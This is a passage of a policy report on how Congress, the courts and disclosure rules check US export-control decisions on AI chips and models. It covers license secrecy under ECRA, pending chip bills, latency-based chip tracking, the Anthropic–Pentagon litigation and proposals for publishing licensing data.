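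Records of how officials reached their decisions would help settle the disagreement. If the papers for a new chip rule cited only intelligence reports and company data, the forums would look unimportant. If officials had relied on another institute's test to restrict a model, or on Wassenaar wording to persuade an ally, the case that the forums matter would be much stronger. Researchers could also compare how fast countries adopted controls that Wassenaar experts had drafted with how fast they copied rules BIS wrote alone. They would need to allow for American pressure, since countries may match a BIS rule quickly for fear of losing access to American technology.

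Britain can test the more hopeful view in 2027, when it leads the G20, whose members include the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use the presidency to pursue common safety standards. A shared method for testing models would be useful to security officials even if it were not binding, provided the American agencies used it and gave British testers access to the models in time.

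## How Congress, courts and disclosure check the decisions

Most records of how officials decided on a chip or a model are confidential by law. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) limits who can see how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses its powers and who can challenge its decisions.

### What outsiders can't see or challenge

The confidentiality rule, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, requires BIS to withhold from the public license applications, the decisions on them, its advice on how its rules apply to particular products, and evidence from its investigations, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that release is in the national interest. The department can therefore publish figures that suit it and withhold the rest, as BIS did when it announced only its approvals for Entity List companies in 2025.

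A court can still review whether a document falls under the rule. After BIS put the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022, the company's law firm requested the proposal behind the End-User Review Committee's decision. BIS found 553 pages and at first withheld them all. WorldECR (2025) reports that a federal judge, John Bates, ruled in October 2025 that the bureau hadn't justified its secrecy under either ECRA or the exemption for classified information. By then YMTC had been on the list for nearly three years, and getting the documents wouldn't remove it from the list.

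Challenging the decision itself is harder. ECRA exempts BIS from the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that lets companies ask a judge to overturn an arbitrary decision. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers, but such claims are hard to win. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, which had argued that BIS lacked the authority to list it over alleged human rights abuses.

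BIS must offer a company a formal hearing before fining it, but it can add a company to the Entity List without one, even though a listing can cost the company far more than a fine.

Congress gets some warning that the public doesn't. Before BIS changes its regulations, the president must notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee and explain the reasons. The law doesn't set a minimum notice period, and the committees can't stop the change.

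### How a committee can publish license records

The chair and the senior minority member of a committee that oversees export controls can each demand any license record. But only the full committee can publish confidential records, and it must first determine that withholding them is "contrary to the national interest." Inquisitr reports that members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on November 19, 2026, to make the Nvidia and AMD records public. The committee credited its chairman, Brian Mast, with releasing them that day, but he needed the committee's approval to do so.

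Committees had rarely used this power. In October 2021 the same committee released figures on suppliers to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Reuters reported that these suppliers had received licenses worth more than $100 billion in about six months. The 2026 release went further by naming AI chip buyers and giving the number of chips approved for each.

The need for a vote probably explains much of the restraint. Members of the president's party have little reason to embarrass his administration, and members of either party may worry about exposing American companies' business plans. Those concerns mattered less than usual in November 2026, when Nvidia was in the middle of the Megaspeed scandal and Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, thought BIS had approved the licenses with "little scrutiny."

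Outside experts drew opposite conclusions from the records. Chris McGuire, who had worked on the 2022 chip controls, questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, said BIS didn't look careless to him because it had approved only about a quarter of the chips. BIS responded that it had also given Congress information on denials, so the committee may have published only part of what it had.

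Committees can also question people under oath. They published the full transcript of their interview with Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, on December 7, five days after it took place, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026). Senators voted in early December to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he skips a hearing planned for December 17. Federal prosecutors have also publicly alleged, in an indictment, that Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

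Lawmakers in the minority have weaker tools. *Wyden, Schumer, Warren, and Cortez Masto Press Trump to Restore Export Controls*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, describes a letter in which eight Democratic senators pressed Trump to restore the export controls he had suspended in his truce with China. BIS later extended the suspension of its subsidiaries rule anyway. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, so they will be able to call hearings, issue subpoenas and vote to release license records without Republican support.

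### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress can also change who makes the decisions. Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, less than two weeks after Trump announced the H200 sales. The bill follows the procedure Congress has used since 1976 to review foreign arms sales, as the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) explains. Commerce would have to send Congress each proposed license for advanced AI chips and wait 30 days, during which lawmakers could block the license by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* lists the covered destinations as China, Russia, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro.

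This power is limited because the president can veto a joint resolution. Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. It has never blocked an arms sale by joint resolution. In 2019 it passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. Resolutions against chip sales might attract larger majorities. Lawfare notes that the House committee approved the bill by 42 to 2 in January 2026, despite criticism from the White House AI czar.

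The bill's notice requirement may matter more than the veto. The public learned of the H200 approvals months after BIS granted them, but under the bill lawmakers would see each license beforehand and could question Commerce while it could still change the decision. The review could also extend the 90-day licensing process to 120 days. With arms sales, senior members of the foreign affairs committees often delay a deal informally before the State Department sends Congress the official notice. If the same custom developed for chips, a few lawmakers could hold up a license in private, much as Commerce officials can now.

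The bill has changed since Mast introduced it. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the draft covered any chip at least as capable as the H20. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* described provisions that would have ended existing licenses and blocked new ones until the administration submitted a security strategy.

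The version in the 2026 defense bill would also bar American companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). This would take more power from the president than the 30-day review. Unless the final text allows exceptions, Trump couldn't approve Blackwell sales as he did H200 sales, and supporters would have to persuade Congress to change the law.

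### American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act, which Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced in November 2025 (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), would give American customers priority for chips over buyers in arms-embargoed countries. An American company that wanted the same chips could in effect hold up a sale to China, even if BIS thought the sale was safe. This would shift power from Commerce and the chipmakers to American buyers, some of which compete with the Chinese companies placing the orders.

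Nvidia lobbied against the bill with White House support. Congress left it out of the 2025 defense package, and it isn't among the three export-control bills in the 2026 package. But BIS adopted part of the idea in January 2026, when it required H200 exporters to certify that Chinese orders wouldn't delay American ones. American buyers can't enforce those certifications, because BIS judges them itself and could drop the requirement with another rule.

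### Tracking chips

The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require checks on the location of advanced chips after export. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three possible methods: inspecting data centers, having companies attest to a chip's location, and having the chip send a signal.

A server can check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. Data travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 4 milliseconds, or 2 milliseconds each way, the chip is at most about 400 kilometers away. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow connection could make a chip seem farther away than it is, but a smuggler couldn't make a chip in Shanghai reply fast enough to seem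 to be in Singapore. But he might get another device in Singapore to reply for it, so the chip also has to prove its identity.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Democratic Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. But Faisal reports that on November 30 the company said it would require some foreign cloud customers to use software that can track processors for government audits, which supports Foster's account.

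Commerce would learn more about where chips end up, but could no longer choose to leave them untracked. With such checks, investigators might have found out sooner whether Megaspeed's chips had gone to China.

### Controlling remote access

The Remote Access Security Act would extend ECRA to the use of controlled items over a network, including through cloud services, according to FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, and The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* lists it as pending before the Senate Banking Committee.

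BIS issued a rule in November without waiting for the bill, but the rule restricts only the chips that go into a data center. The bill would let the bureau regulate the rental of chips, even those that arrived years earlier. Commerce would gain power over cloud companies and their foreign customers.

The bill might also affect AI models. If its definition of a controlled item covered the model in question, it could strengthen the legal basis for a letter like the one on Fable 5, which treated online use as an export.

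| Bill | Who would gain power | Who would lose it | Status on December 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Congress | The president and Commerce | In the House's final defense bill |
| GAIN AI Act | American chip buyers | Commerce and chipmakers | Not among the export-control bills in the defense package |
| Chip Security Act | Commerce, through better information | Chipmakers and their customers | In the House's final defense bill |
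| Remote Access Security Act | Commerce | Cloud companies and foreign tenants | Passed by the House; pending in the Senate |

Some of the fourth bill may pass as part of the defense bill. Faisal reports that that bill's AI OVERWATCH text also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers.

### One chairman's approval

Individual members of Congress can also block export measures. Senator Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defense bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), but the export measures still needed the approval of Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott first signaled his support on December 3, shortly before he led a public hearing with Nvidia's chief executive,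 Jensen Huang.

By December 9, Congress was on track to pass the defense package within days, according to The Business Times. The package also contained the MATCH Act, which would pressure allies that make chipmaking equipment. Trump could veto the whole package, but Congress overrode his December 2020 veto of the annual defense bill.

Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The change of majority won't necessarily hurt the measures in the package, because Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's top Democrat, supports all three.

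### Anthropic and the Pentagon in court

Judges never ruled on Commerce's June letter to Anthropic, which the department soon withdrew. The company's separate dispute with the Pentagon better shows how courts treat security decisions about AI. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

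The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other, 2 to 1. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

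The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that Anthropic requested a rehearing on October 13. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

American judges usually defer to the government on security risks. Assessing a risk means making a prediction, and a judge can't wait to see whether it comes true. Officials may also have intelligence and technical knowledge that the court lacks, and the president is still responsible for defense if a judge wrongly overrules them. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), when it refused to let an outside board review the merits of the Navy's denial of a security clearance. The Court added that Congress could provide for closer review.

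That reasoning works better for deciding whether a risk exists than for deciding why officials acted. Judges regularly use ordinary evidence, such as dates and public statements, to decide whether an employer fired someone for complaining. They can use the same kind of evidence to decide whether the government retaliated against a company. This may partly explain the split, since the California court focused on the government's motive and the appeals majority focused on the risk.

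The appeals majority's argument could apply beyond Anthropic to any developer that runs a closed model, including OpenAI and Google, because each can change how its model behaves. The government could answer that Anthropic had shown it wanted to limit military use and might act on that wish. But that would make the company's stated views part of the evidence against it, which is close to what the California court condemned.

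A chip exporter would probably have a harder time in court. ECRA rules out the ordinary claim that a decision was arbitrary, and an exporter whose application is still pending at BIS may have no public statements to use as evidence of a bad motive. Litigation is also slow. Anthropic, already under a Pentagon designation in the spring, waited months for the appeals ruling, while Commerce imposed and lifted its controls on Fable 5 in less than three weeks.

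### Secrecy and its costs

Companies have good reasons to want their license applications kept confidential, because an application can reveal a customer, a quantity and a delivery plan that a competitor could use. In an older case published by Justia, Commerce argued that even the names of license holders, combined with other available information, could reveal competitively significant facts. Commerce had also promised applicants confidentiality. Companies may give officials less information if they expect it to appear in the press.

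The government has its own reasons for keeping some information secret. If BIS explained exactly why it distrusted a buyer, the buyer might work out who had informed on it. Announcing a restriction in advance also gives buyers time to stockpile.

The November release shows that license data can also matter to investors. Nvidia's shares fell 3.3 percent that day and AMD's 7.7 percent, while the Nasdaq index fell 2.2 percent. Other news may have contributed, but investors probably learned something new from the release.

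Secrecy also hides mistakes. According to the House committee, Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, although Nvidia's applications named two firms that Mast suspects are smuggling fronts. Reporters found both firms' offices empty. Outsiders could catch more of what BIS's officers miss, but only if they know which companies to look at.

The arguments for secrecy are strongest while a decision is pending and when disclosure would reveal names or intelligence sources. They are much weaker for totals, especially old ones.

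### Ways to disclose more

BIS already prepares much of the information. Under the U.S. Code, Commerce must report to Congress by December 31 each year on subjects including processing times and approved licenses for "proscribed persons." The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* requires another annual report to congressional committees, covering both license applications and checks on how buyers use the goods. Commerce could publish a version without company names. The secretary wouldn't need a new law because ECRA already allows a release in the national interest.

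BIS could also publish quarterly totals, after a six-month delay, showing how many advanced chips companies had asked to export to each country and how many it had approved, refused, returned or left pending. The delay matters because so few companies sell these chips. If BIS had published only the total of 572,000 chips it approved for the seven largest Chinese buyers, AMD could have subtracted its own 300,000 and learned that Nvidia had approval for 272,000. Six months later, that figure would be less useful to a competitor.

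Figures on disagreements between departments would help outsiders judge the committees. BIS could report how often each department opposed a license, how often the Operating Committee's chair overruled it and how often the department appealed. These figures would help settle the argument over whether Commerce wins too often, without identifying any company. BIS could also report how many approved Entity List additions it hadn't yet published, though a large number might lead nervous companies to stockpile.

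Congress could let officials keep using fast, private letters but make each one expire after 60 days unless BIS published its reasons, leaving out any classified details. A letter like the one to Anthropic could still take effect overnight.

Some checks don't require making confidential information public. A judge can read classified evidence in private and publish a ruling that leaves it out. Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office already have a right to see license records, although they can share confidential ones only with Congress. They could sample chip licenses from a year earlier, find out where the chips went, and tell the committees how often the exporter's "low" risk rating had been right.
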